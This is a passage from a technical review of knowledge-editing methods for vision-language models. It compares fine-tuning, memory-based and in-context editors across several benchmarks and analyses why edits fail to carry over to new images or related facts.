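*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning, preference training and editing on a much larger scale, with 25,792 pieces of knowledge. About half are updates, for which GPT-4o invented different answers to questions that two models already answered correctly, mostly about plants, birds and buildings. The rest is new knowledge from Wikipedia entries that appeared between February and November 2025, mostly about celebrities, films and sport. The test uses a different picture and a reworded question.

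The table shows results for InternVL2.5-8B. The first three columns of scores give the percentage of outputs that contain the relevant answer. MME is a general benchmark for vision-language models, run here after training on the updates.

| Method | Updated answer | Outdated answer | New knowledge | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 100.0 | 5.0 | 1,688 |
| Right passage in the prompt | 67.0 | 6.5 | 76.0 | – |
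| Full fine-tuning | 35.2 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 499 |
| LoRA | 29.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 985 |
| SimPO (preference training) | 33.2 | 3.9 | 17.4 | 469 |
| GRACE | 0.6 | 30.2 | 0.3 | – |
| WISE | 6.1 | 39.5 | 6.5 | 1,673 |

After preference training, the model gave the old answers slightly less often but did not give the right ones more often. WISE preserved almost all of the model's general abilities, but on new knowledge it was barely better than no editing. On updates it was worse than no editing, because it removed more than half of the old answers and replaced very few with the intended ones. GRACE was worse still. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were similar, except that fine-tuning did even more damage.

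Fu and colleagues conclude that editing methods can't support large-scale, continual updating, because they usually handle at most 3,000 consecutive edits. But the fine-tuned models went through the whole set of facts six times in batches of 16, so they revisited early facts before training ended. Work on text-only models suggests that this difference matters a good deal. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, while editing in a batch still works after 10,000. Evidently, weights can hold thousands of edits, and the failures come from adding them separately.

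Memory-based editors can also hold many edits. HoReN, a text-only editor by Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), keeps a codebook like GRACE's but matches queries to stored keys by direction alone. Before each lookup, it moves the query towards a stored pattern so that a reworded question reaches the same entry. Its overall score stayed above 0.93 through 50,000 successive edits to question-answering facts. For an edit about a gesture, a second photograph of that gesture would also have to reach the right entry, and nobody has shown that this works.

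The prompt's lead over fine-tuning was 32 points for updates and 59 for new knowledge, though some of this difference could arise because the two halves of the benchmark cover different subjects. Personal knowledge is more like new knowledge, since a model has no old answer about a user's mug, so it may gain the most from staying outside the weights. On the updates, full fine-tuning reached 33% accuracy on questions about living things and 43% on those about architecture. If that gap reflects variation within a species, it is weak evidence that fine-tuning handles visual concepts less well than individual buildings.

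For personal knowledge, a memory-based editor can also keep a separate store for each person. None of these scores measure that practical advantage. Du and colleagues put five users' possessions into one set of weights, where one user's question could bring up another user's habits.

### Combining the two

Pan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both families in an editor called UniKE. It learns each edit as a few extra neurons in the model's last four layers. It also stores hidden states from worked examples, which act like IKE's demonstrations without taking up room in the prompt.

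For each query, UniKE retrieves the 40 closest stored states and mixes them into the output of the attention module:

$$h=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{input}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{know}}$$

Here h_input is what the module would normally produce, h_know is what it gets from the stored examples, and α is the similarity between them, so irrelevant examples have little influence. (The paper's formula attaches α to the other term, but its explanation and its tests with fixed values fit this version.)

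The extra neurons then add their own contribution to the layer's MLP:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{edit}}(q)=\text{MLP}(q)+o\,(V+\beta\zeta)$$

The vector o represents how strongly the new neurons respond to the input q, and V holds the values they write. The direction ζ runs from the model's average state when it answers wrongly to its average state when it answers correctly, and β sets the strength of ζ. Because V comes from a single example, it tends to fit that example too closely, and ζ is meant to correct this.

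Simply adding IKE's prompt to the extra neurons did not work well. For edits to visual questions on MiniGPT-4, that combination scored 71.8% on new pictures and 50.1% on image locality. Moving the demonstrations into the hidden states raised these scores to 89.6% and 85.3%, and the full method reached 92.8% and 88.8%. The next table shows the full method's results after 1, 10 and 20 edits.

| Method | Reliability | New picture | Image locality |
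|---|---|---|---|
| UniKE | 98.0 → 91.5 → 88.9 | 92.8 → 85.4 → 81.2 | 88.8 → 83.1 → 79.6 |
| MEND | 98.8 → 90.6 → 85.1 | 82.2 → 79.5 → 75.7 | 81.1 → 76.1 → 73.9 |
| SERAC | 87.7 → 87.4 → 87.1 | 85.9 → 82.7 → 81.0 | 14.2 → 12.5 → 10.7 |

UniKE has the best overall balance, but its performance declines as edits accumulate, as it does with parameter updates. Its lead over SERAC on new pictures shrinks from 6.9 points to 0.2 after 20 edits. This makes sense because UniKE's store holds general examples, while the edits themselves are in the neurons. SERAC seems to behave differently here than in Du and colleagues' single-edit tests. Here it applies its edits reliably, but it also applies them to nearly every other picture.

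Pan and colleagues tested UniKE on the questions and captions in MMEdit, so their results don't show how it would handle edits about a gesture with a rule attached or a user's possessions.

### What each family costs

In-context editors require more computation for every question. In the tests on cultural concepts, IKE put 32 worked examples before each question. When Pan and colleagues increased the number of examples, edits generally carried over better but also changed more unrelated answers.

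A memory-based editor has to search a growing store for every query. For the smallest Qwen3-VL, GRACE saves 12,288 numbers per edit, while WISE adds a fixed copy of about 25 million weights, so GRACE needs more space after roughly 2,000 edits. Both amounts are small by current standards. Retrieval errors are likely to be a bigger problem, because a user who gets the old rule can't tell whether the edit was missing or the search failed to find it.

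Parameter updates add nothing to the prompt and need no search. However, MEND needs an auxiliary network, which must be retrained whenever the underlying weights change much. For the same small Qwen3-VL, this network has 189 million weights, more than twice the 75 million it edits. With plain fine-tuning, the main extra work is repairing the damage, either by restoring an earlier copy of the model or by retraining on all the edits together.

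If the model is replaced, fine-tuned edits are lost with the old weights, and GRACE's keys become unusable because they are hidden states of the old network. The facts and pictures that Wang and colleagues store for VICE would still be usable, since its scope check relies on a separate CLIP encoder, although the new model might need different demonstrations to use them well.

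## How much of the gap comes from how it is measured?

A common claim about vision-language models is that edits of anything beyond single entities carry over to new pictures far less well. Three relevant benchmarks all tested MEND, an editor that learns to adjust the fine-tuning gradient. The table shows MEND's single-edit scores on each, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Kind of knowledge | Original picture | New picture | Drop |
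|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2Edit, BLIP2-OPT | Entity | 90.7 | 67.4 | 23.3 |
| M2Edit, BLIP2-OPT | Relation | 80.4 | 55.3 | 25.1 |
| M2Edit, BLIP2-OPT | Action | 98.2 | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| MMKE-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 | Entity | 47.2 | 46.6 | 0.6 |
| MMKE-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 | Semantic | 46.6 | 45.9 | 0.7 |
| MMKE-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 | User-specific | 45.1 | 44.9 | 0.3 |
| CulturalBind, Qwen3-VL 4B | Concept | 92.3 | 85.9 | 6.4 |
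| CulturalBind, Gemma 3 12B | Concept | 86.6 | 62.7 | 23.9 |

With MEND, only M2Edit's results for actions support the claim. CulturalBind has no entity edits to compare with, and its drops depend heavily on the method. On Qwen3-VL 4B, they range from 2 points for WISE with text-based routing to 73 for connector fine-tuning, with language-model fine-tuning at 37.

The two entity rows differ by almost 23 points, about as much as entities and actions differ within M2Edit. Fine-tuning results on entities vary even more, with a loss of 50 points in the tests by Zhou and colleagues but only about four on VLKEB, according to figures that Du and colleagues quote. The benchmark and model together seem to matter at least as much as the kind of knowledge.

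### Portability without an edit

Du and colleagues base much of their argument on portability, which requires a model to recall a second fact for entities and to read a composite picture for everything else. If the composite is just a harder test, the gap should already exist in an unedited model. They don't report portability for unedited models, but SERAC is a fair substitute because it seems to have applied hardly any of its edits. The table shows how many points portability falls below the entity score, for SERAC and for the average of the other five methods.

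| Model | Semantic, SERAC | Semantic, others | User-specific, SERAC | User-specific, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 16.0 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23.1 | 25.1 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 26.6 | 24.7 |

Methods that edit the model widen the gap by less than three points, and in two cases they narrow it, so nearly all of the gap seems to come from the difference between the tests. The best evidence for a real difference comes from LLaVA-1.5, where IKE scored 11 points above SERAC for entities, 9 for user-specific knowledge and 5 for semantic knowledge.

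### Points lost and share kept

An edit that starts at 45% can't lose 47 points, so low reliability limits the drop a benchmark can show. This also affects comparisons within M2Edit, where relation edits start lower than the others. One remedy is to measure the share of the original score that remains on a new picture.

Averaged over KE, MEND, SERAC, ROME and MLE on BLIP2-OPT, scores drop by 21 points for entities, 28 for relations and 42 for actions. They keep 76%, 62% and 56% of their starting values, respectively. Relations are therefore closer to entities when the drop is measured in points, but closer to actions when it is measured by share. MEND accounts for most of the small extra drop for relations. Actions do worst on both measures, so low starting scores don't explain their result.

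The share of a score that remains after a change of picture is misleading when the unedited model already gets part of that score. On MMKE-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 got between 29% and 42% of the tokens right before any edit, and it may well still get those tokens right with a new picture, whether or not the edit carries over.

### Scoring with the correct answer fed in

Many editing studies score answers by teacher forcing, a procedure borrowed from training. To test the third token of an answer, the tester supplies the correct first two, whatever the model would have written itself. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary use. Under teacher forcing, the predicted token at position j is

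$$\hat y_j=\arg\max_v\;p_\theta\left(v\mid x,\,y^*_{<j}\right)$$

where x is the question and y* is the correct answer. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens instead, so one mistake can spoil the rest.

Suppose an instrument's name takes four tokens, and a model given the first can predict the other three. A model that fails to recognise the instrument still scores 75%. If an edit works on the original picture but fails on every new one, the score drops by only 25 points, compared with 100 for a one-token name. Most of M2Edit's answers are single words, so this kind of partial credit can inflate its scores less.

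Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the inflation in text-only models. They built a test, QAEdit, from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct the errors of Llama-2-7B-chat. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but the edited models answered only 38.5% of these questions correctly under realistic conditions, in which the questions came with instructions, the model wrote its own answer and stopped by itself, and a second model judged the answer.

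They also varied the conditions separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. Their results, arranged in order, show how much each change lowers the score. Each table row keeps the changes from the rows above, and scores are in percent.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
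| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A judge marks the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Ending teacher forcing lowers scores by 8 to 38 points. For every method except GRACE, letting the model decide when to stop causes a larger drop. The usual evaluation cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model generates after that. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target, "April 1st", and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The full answer is bad, but the model had learned the target, so part of the drop reflects poor stopping rather than a failed edit.

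Realistic scoring can also make a drop look smaller. In the main experiments on QAEdit, rewording the question lowered the average score from 95.6% to 77.9% under the usual method, but only from 38.9% to 35.1% under realistic conditions. The drop shrank from about 18 points to about 4 because so few edits worked even with the original wording. These tests changed only the wording, but the same thing could happen with new images.

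Replacing token scores with a judge brings other problems. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) warns that judge models are biased on very short answers, and most editing datasets have targets of fewer than five tokens.

### Easy pictures and telling questions

According to the statistics in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, the two pictures used to test a concept edit are less alike than a random pair from VLKEB about 74% of the time. Two pictures of the same concept have an average similarity of 0.756, not far above the 0.688 for the unrelated pictures that test locality. The comparison doesn't cover M2Edit or MMKE-Bench's personal items and gestures, whose pictures may include neighbouring frames from one video.

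An edited model may also score well on a new picture because it answers from the question alone. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that teaches a model that a boy's shoes are black. When asked a similar question, the edited model still answers "black" if it is shown yellow shoes or no picture at all. This edit would look perfect on an ordinary test with a second photograph of the black shoes.

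Their evaluation, De-VQA, finds such cases by pairing the edit's question, a similar question and two unrelated ones with the edit's image, two other images or no image. One test pairs the edit's question with a random image, which is close to what MMKE-Bench lacks. But any answer other than the edited one counts as a success, so a model that produces nonsense would pass.

Ma, Hong and colleagues, in *ComprehendEdit*, propose two measures that look at questions from the same dataset as the edit. They first divide these questions by whether the unedited model answers them correctly:

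- The Knowledge Generalization Index is the share of previously wrong answers that are right after the edit.
- The Knowledge Preservation Index is the share of previously right answers that are still right.

An unedited model scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second by design, so an edit gets no credit for answers the model already got right. To save computation, Ma and colleagues test only the four most similar and four least similar questions for each edit, judging similarity by picture in one version and by wording in the other. They drop the usual test of image generality because a generated second picture can change the content.

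The preservation index detects damage that ordinary locality misses. In one set of tests on MiniGPT-4, with one nearest and one farthest neighbour, the editor proposed with the index kept 81.6% of answers about unrelated pictures but only 8.8% of the correct answers to questions chosen by picture similarity. In an example of such damage from the extended version of *ComprehendEdit* (2024), SERAC taught BLIP-2 to call a bird a parrot. The model then also called a gorilla a parrot, and it answered "par" when asked to count the birds in another picture.

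The generalization index is less useful for comparing kinds of knowledge. Correcting a model's name for a parrot should not help it count skyscrapers, yet both questions can belong to the same dataset. A low score may therefore mean only that most of the other errors were unrelated to the edit.

### When a false edit has no single right answer

After a counterfactual edit, it may be unclear what the model should say. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis suggested choosing the possible world most similar to ours, but often no world is clearly the closest.

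For pictures, the familiar case is relabelling the nadaswaram as an oboe, which leaves the correct label for real oboes undefined. Image generality has the same problem. Suppose an M2Edit edit teaches a model that a running woman is "sitting". This could mean that "sitting" is now the word for running, so a dog running on a beach is sitting too, or that the model was wrong about this one picture and the dog is still running. The second interpretation is arguably closer to the real world, but the benchmark counts only "sitting" as correct for the dog. Some of the failures it records may therefore be reasonable responses to a strange instruction.

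A false fact about Messi doesn't have this problem, because a second photograph shows the same man. But M2Edit's entities are mostly categories, such as capybaras, so the ambiguity affects its entities as well as its actions and is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them. The ambiguity is a bigger obstacle to comparing M2Edit with CulturalBind, whose edits are true, or with personal edits, which usually contradict nothing.

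### A fair comparison

A decisive experiment would use several methods to edit entities, concepts, actions and personal items in the same current model. The edits could attach invented names, all the same length in tokens, to people, instruments, gestures and mugs that the model can't already name. The edits then wouldn't have to overwrite old names, and the unedited model would score close to zero.

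The question for every kind would reveal equally little about the answer, for instance "What is the name for this?" The model would generate the whole answer itself, including where it ends, and only the full name would count as correct. Researchers would adjust each method until reliability was about the same across the four kinds, then test image generality only on edits that had worked on the original picture.

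Each edit would also need near misses, such as a relative who looks similar, an oboe, a corner signal, or a colleague's mug of the same model. The rate at which the model gives the new name for genuine second pictures, minus the rate for these near misses, would show how much of the success depends on recognition.

Matching the pictures is harder, because actions naturally vary more than faces do. If researchers used only very similar pictures of an action, they would remove part of what makes the edit difficult. They could instead collect second pictures at several levels of similarity s and split the difference between entities (E) and actions (A) into two parts:

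$$G_E-G_A=\sum_s p_E(s)\,[g_E(s)-g_A(s)]+\sum_s[p_E(s)-p_A(s)]\,g_A(s)$$

Here G is overall image generality, g(s) is image generality at similarity s, and p(s) is the share of realistic second pictures with that similarity. The first sum is the difference between the kinds when the pictures are equally similar. The second is the part of the gap that comes from actions having more varied pictures.

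For example, suppose entity edits and action edits both carry over to 90% of similar pictures and 50% of dissimilar ones. If 80% of the entity pictures are similar but only 20% of the action pictures are, the overall scores are 82% for entities and 58% for actions. The gap is 24 points, although the editor handles both kinds of edit equally well at each level of similarity.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 300 independent edits of each kind and scores around 60%, a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each kind, that threshold would fall to about 4 points. The edits would also have to cover many different gestures and actions, because a thousand pictures of the same 47 verbs, the number in M2Edit, would provide much less independent evidence.

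## Why does an edit made on one image fail on another?

Suppose an edit teaches a model the new offside signal from one photograph, and the model then gets a second photograph wrong. The two photographs may look too different. The edit may have tied the signal to an incidental detail, such as the floodlights, or to the wording of the question. Or the model may be unable to recognize the position of the arms and flag. All four explanations have some evidence, but hardly any of it comes from edits to gestures or scene relations.

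### Members of a category look less alike

An edit about a building has to work on other images of the same building, but an edit about the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, has to work on images of other nadaswarams. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* used SigLIP 2 to compare the image used for the edit with the image used to test it, in 2,000 samples from each benchmark. The average similarity was 0.756 for cultural concepts and about 0.85 for the entities in VLKEB and MMKE-Bench.

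The concept pairs' scores also vary more than VLKEB's, with a standard deviation of 0.124 compared with 0.073. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about one concept pair in six falls below 0.63, while almost no VLKEB pair does.

A least-squares update such as ROME's shifts the output for a new picture in proportion to the similarity between its key and the edit's key. If the keys had the same similarities as these SigLIP 2 features, a second picture of a concept would receive about 76% of the correction, and a second picture from VLKEB about 85%. That difference is fairly small. The unrelated pictures in CulturalBind are a bigger problem, because they would receive 69% at their average similarity of 0.688. The scores vary so widely that an unrelated picture would be closer to the edit than the second picture about a third of the time. This is a hard case, since the unrelated pictures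 were chosen partly for their resemblance to the edit.

Real keys depend on the question and the model as well as the picture, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. Methods also get widely different results on the same pictures, so similarity alone can't explain the failures. A more direct test would be to sort the edits by image similarity and check whether dissimilar pairs fail more often.

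The evidence here comes from concepts, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement for gestures or scene relations. Two pictures of an action can differ in almost everything except the action, so their similarity is probably even lower than for concepts. A user's mug is a single object, so it should behave more like an entity.

### The edit attaches to the background

A second photograph may also show the same subject in a different setting. Wang and colleagues, who designed VICE, tested this with WATERBIRD-EDIT, a set of edits about whether a bird lives on land or water. They started from a public collection of 11,788 bird photographs, assigned each of the 200 species one habitat, and had a vision-language model record whether each photograph showed any water. They then took 500 photographs with wrong answers about habitat and corrected those answers one after another. Each test asked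 the same question about another photograph of the same species, so the right answer stayed the same even if the background changed.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these second photographs. The worst-group gap is the overall score minus the lowest score among the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | All | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land | Worst-group gap | All, background masked |
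|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 24.3 | 87.8 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 | 16.1 | 92.4 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 4.7 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuning did worst on water birds photographed on water, which one might expect to be the easiest group. The mix of edits is probably the reason. Of the 208 edits about water birds, 190 had a land background, presumably because the unedited models seldom got a water bird on water wrong. Of the 125 edits with water in the background, 107 had the answer "land". A model could fit most of the edits with water in the background by learning to answer "land" whenever the picture showed water. The fine-tuned model seems to have done this, since it was most accurate on land birds near water.

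LiveEdit made the more familiar mistake of doing worse on land birds when they were near water. It got 96.2% of them right on land but only 67.7% near water, perhaps because the edit sometimes didn't apply and the model gave its old answer.

Wang and colleagues also masked out the background and left only the bird. LiveEdit's score rose from 83.8% to 92.4%, so the background accounted for about half of its errors. Fine-tuning gained only 2.6 points, and most of its errors remained. VICE lost 4.4 points. Wang and colleagues see VICE's strong score on masked pictures as a sign that the background does it little harm, but a method that ignored the background should lose nothing without it. Some of the loss may be because a cut-out bird is an unusual picture.

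Much of VICE's 4.7-point gap could be noise. With about 125 pictures in each group, chance alone would put the worst group roughly two points below the average.

Some of the labels are also wrong. The published list counts the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee as water birds, but they are songbirds. A model that correctly calls a towhee a land bird would be marked wrong, and the edit would teach it the wrong label. These species may well be common among the 190 edits of water birds on land. If so, some of fine-tuning's errors come from wrong labels rather than from the background, which would fit the small gain from masking.

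WATERBIRD-EDIT provides direct evidence about categories because its edits concern whole species. But it has only two possible answers, so it doesn't test whether a model associates a new name with the background in the same way.

For actions, the explanation rests on analogy, but unedited models do depend on the background when recognizing actions. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded actors miming actions such as a basketball shot and transferred the movements to an animated figure. They placed the figure on a blank background, a matching one such as a basketball court, or a misleading one such as a living room. Given four options, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right action 52.3% of the time on the blank background, 68.6% on the matching one and 37.2% on the misleading one. People scored at least 98.5% on all three.

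Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may do better. Still, if a model already uses the court to recognise the shot, an edit that renames the shot could easily link the new name to the court.

### The model answers from the question

Han and colleagues use the term transient blindness for failures like the edit about black shoes, where the model ignored the picture. The two most informative combinations of question and picture in their De-VQA tests are the edit's own question with an unrelated picture and the same question with no picture.

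The next table shows how often models gave the edited answer after an edit with MEND, in percent.

| Model and edits | Second picture of the same thing | Unrelated picture | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, MMEdit questions | 99.8 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, MMEdit questions | 99.5 | 97.0 | 91.5 |
| BLIP-2, VLKEB entities | 98.2 | 87.1 | 0.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, VLKEB entities | 99.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 |

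(The paper gives slightly different image and text generality for some methods but identical figures for MEND in all four settings, so the first column may contain a copying error.)

On the MMEdit questions, only about seven points of BLIP-2's image generality score depended on what the picture showed. With VLKEB's entities, the edited models needed a picture, but almost any picture worked.

LiveEdit looks even worse, giving the edited answer for at least 99.5% of unrelated pictures in all four settings. Its image generality, the same rate for genuine second pictures, was only 77% to 87%. It would be odd for an unrelated picture to trigger an edit more reliably than a genuine second picture, so the scoring may partly explain these results.

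To find the cause, Han and colleagues traced which tokens contributed most to the answer. After an edit with MEND, the image tokens contributed less in the last layers of the language model, which MEND had changed. On inputs similar to the edit, BLIP-2's predictions at the text tokens changed about 40 times as much as those at the image tokens. That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the image tokens come before the question in these models and can't be affected by it. An edit that depends on the question therefore has to appear mainly in the text tokens.

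Applying MEND to the connector instead gives a better clue. On the MMEdit questions, BLIP-2 gave the edited answer for 31.5% of unrelated pictures, and MiniGPT-4 for 5.5%. But when the models saw the original picture with a similar question that had a different answer, they gave the edited answer at least 98% of the time. The picture seems to trigger connector edits, whatever the question is. This fits the poor results of connector fine-tuning on second pictures of cultural concepts. Edits to the language model produced the edited answer on those similar questions almost as often, so either the wording or the picture could trigger them.

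An edited model's tendency to ignore the image explains failures in which the right answer depends on the image, such as calling a corner signal "offside" because the question is the same as in the edit. It can't explain why MEND's action edits did so much worse on new images in M2Edit, because ignoring the image raises scores for image generality.

Some of this evidence goes beyond entities. MMEdit's questions are mostly about ordinary objects in everyday photographs, and the medical edits by Zhu and colleagues caused the same kind of damage. Nobody appears to have run the test for gestures, scene relations or personal items.

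### The model can't read the arrangement

A vision-language model can encode the offside rule correctly and still fail to distinguish a flag held level from one held low. This failure is much more likely for some kinds of action than for others.

*FewMMBench* (2026) found that good current models easily recognize ordinary actions in still pictures. The 8-billion-parameter Idefics3 got every question about them right after seeing eight worked examples. M2Edit's verbs, such as running and sitting, are also ordinary actions, but BLIP-2 is much older and may have had more trouble with them.

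Specialised actions are much harder. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) contains clips of 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including figure skating, crochet and neurological examinations. In its multiple-choice questions, the wrong options were closely related to the correct action, such as another kind of basketball dunk. With four options, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 69.9% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 45.0%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

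They then simplified the task to yes-or-no questions about whether a clip shows a given action, and added example clips of that action. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

| | No examples | Three example clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| Non-expert people, with definitions | 69.1 | 82.7 |

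Giving the models written definitions of the actions hardly helped. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have this knowledge already but can't match it to small details of movement. The open models did almost as well with a single frame from the middle of the clip as with all of it, which suggests they rely on the scene and its objects.

An edit in MMKE-Bench is mostly a written description. If definitions don't help a model recognise a skating jump, a description of a flag signal may not help it recognise the signal. In-context editors depend on examples, and every one of these models learned far less from three examples than people did.

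Relations between objects in a scene are easier, at least in a controlled setting. In *BARISTA*, Knab, Xhelili and colleagues (2026) gave models single frames from videos of people making coffee, with the objects numbered, and asked for every relation between them. They scored the answers using F1, which combines the share of true relations that the model finds with the share of its answers that are true. A perfect score is 1.

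| Model | All relations | Positions | Hand actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.626 |

Even these strong recent models are worse at identifying what a hand is doing, such as holding or pressing, than at identifying where things are. An edit to the meaning of "holding" would depend on their weaker ability to identify actions.

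*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) swapped the two objects in a picture and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. LLaVA-1.6 answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across only 78.31% of the pairs. A model that made its mistakes at random would be consistent on about 79% or 80% of them. The result therefore shows ordinary errors about left and right, but not necessarily a special difficulty with swapped positions.

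*Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026) tested seven models on 865 clips from thermal cameras and found that they repeatedly mistook a stop gesture for someone lifting a hand. More than half of each model's errors were still in the right broad category of activity, so the models often recognized the general activity but missed the detail. Thermal video is an unusual input, but other studies found similar problems. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) found models unreliable on traffic gestures even with only one person in view, and *FineBench* (2026) found models weaker at understanding people's movements and interactions than at understanding how people handle objects.

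In *SafeGesture* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o correctly named hand gestures from six categories 98.4% of the time but chose the right safety response for the situation only 53.3% of the time. Telling the models in words which gesture they were looking at improved their results by at most 3.2 points. So for simple hand gestures, the problem can lie in the meaning rather than the recognition, and an edit can supply the meaning directly. *RefereeBench* (2026), which asks about fouls and penalties in several sports, tests recognition and knowledge of the rules together. Qwen3-VL scored 47% on it, and its errors could come from misreading the play or misapplying the rules.

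None of these studies edited a model, so they are only indirect evidence about edits. A model also doesn't have to be able to name a concept for an edit to work on a second picture. CulturalBind's edits all concern concepts that the model had failed to name, and many still worked on a second picture, though perhaps not always through recognition. For an edit to carry over, the model's internal representations of two pictures of the same signal must be close together, with a corner signal further away.

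*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compares how well a simple classifier can distinguish categories from a model's visual features with how well the model names them in conversation. Some failures came from features that didn't separate the categories, and others from a weak link between good features and words. An edit has a reasonable chance of repairing that link. But if the features for two flag signals are nearly identical, an edit to the language model has almost no visual difference to use.

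M2Edit's action edits offer an easy way to test how much recognition matters. Before editing, a tester could ask the model what is happening in both pictures of each pair. If the edits fail mainly on pairs where the model gave two different answers, poor recognition is a likely cause. If they fail just as often where it gave the same answer, such as "running," for both pictures, the problem is how the edit generalizes to other images.

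## Why does an edit that succeeds leave related knowledge unchanged?

In the tests on cultural concepts, edits taught models to name an instrument such as the nadaswaram in a photograph but hardly improved their answers about where people play it. An edit seems able to attach a name to a picture without connecting the picture to the information the model has under that name.

### The right name and the wrong facts

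The consistency test in MC-MKE measures this connection. After an edit changes the name the model gives to the person or thing in a picture, the model has to give a fact about the new subject. Zhang and colleagues used only facts that the models could already give in text, so a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer. The table gives results in percent for InstructBLIP (a relative of BLIP-2) and MiniGPT-v2. Zhang and colleagues didn't test IKE on new pictures.

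| Method | InstructBLIP, name | New picture, name | Related fact | MiniGPT-v2, name | New picture, name | Related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, connector | 89.6 | 90.3 | 38.1 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 16.7 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 98.5 | 96.4 | 9.1 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 8.7 |
| MEND, language model | 88.6 | 85.2 | 9.5 | 26.5 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| IKE | 68.3 | – | 49.1 | 47.6 | – | 60.6 |

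After its language model was fine-tuned, InstructBLIP gave the new name for 98.5% of the original pictures and 96.4% of new ones. But it gave the matching fact only 9.1% of the time and correctly named just 0.03% of other pictures.

Fine-tuning the connector gave InstructBLIP a better score for related facts but did almost as much damage, since the model correctly named only 0.34% of other pictures. Perhaps it now identified nearly every picture as the new subject. On MiniGPT-v2, where connector edits did less damage, the score for related facts was also lower.

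IKE scores best on related facts for both models, possibly because its prompt contains the new name as a word, and the model can still look up facts from a word.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, editing a fact in text and then asking for it with a picture. Fine-tuning the language model gave scores above 90% on both models. These scores are less impressive because the edit and the test have the same answer. A model that output "Inter Miami" for every question would pass, and the fine-tuned models kept no more than 4% of their other facts. Changing the name is more informative because the related question has a different answer from the edit.

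### Entity identity confusion

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, asked what such an edit does to the old name. Their benchmark, EC-Bench, has 1,545 counterfactual edits adapted from VLKEB. In one of them, a photograph of the actor Jack Webb gets the name Joseph Cotten. Three kinds of question then test the edited model:

- **Confusion** uses no picture and asks, "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" The answer "Joseph Cotten" counts as confusion.
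- **Old binding** shows the photograph and asks whether the man is best known for playing (A) Joe Friday or (B) Holly Martins. The first is Webb's role, so choosing it suggests that the model still sees Webb.
- **New binding** shows the photograph and asks for a fact about Cotten.

These are the results for single edits to LLaVA-1.5, in percent. A good edit scores low on confusion and old binding, and high in the other two columns.

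| Method | New name | Confusion | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
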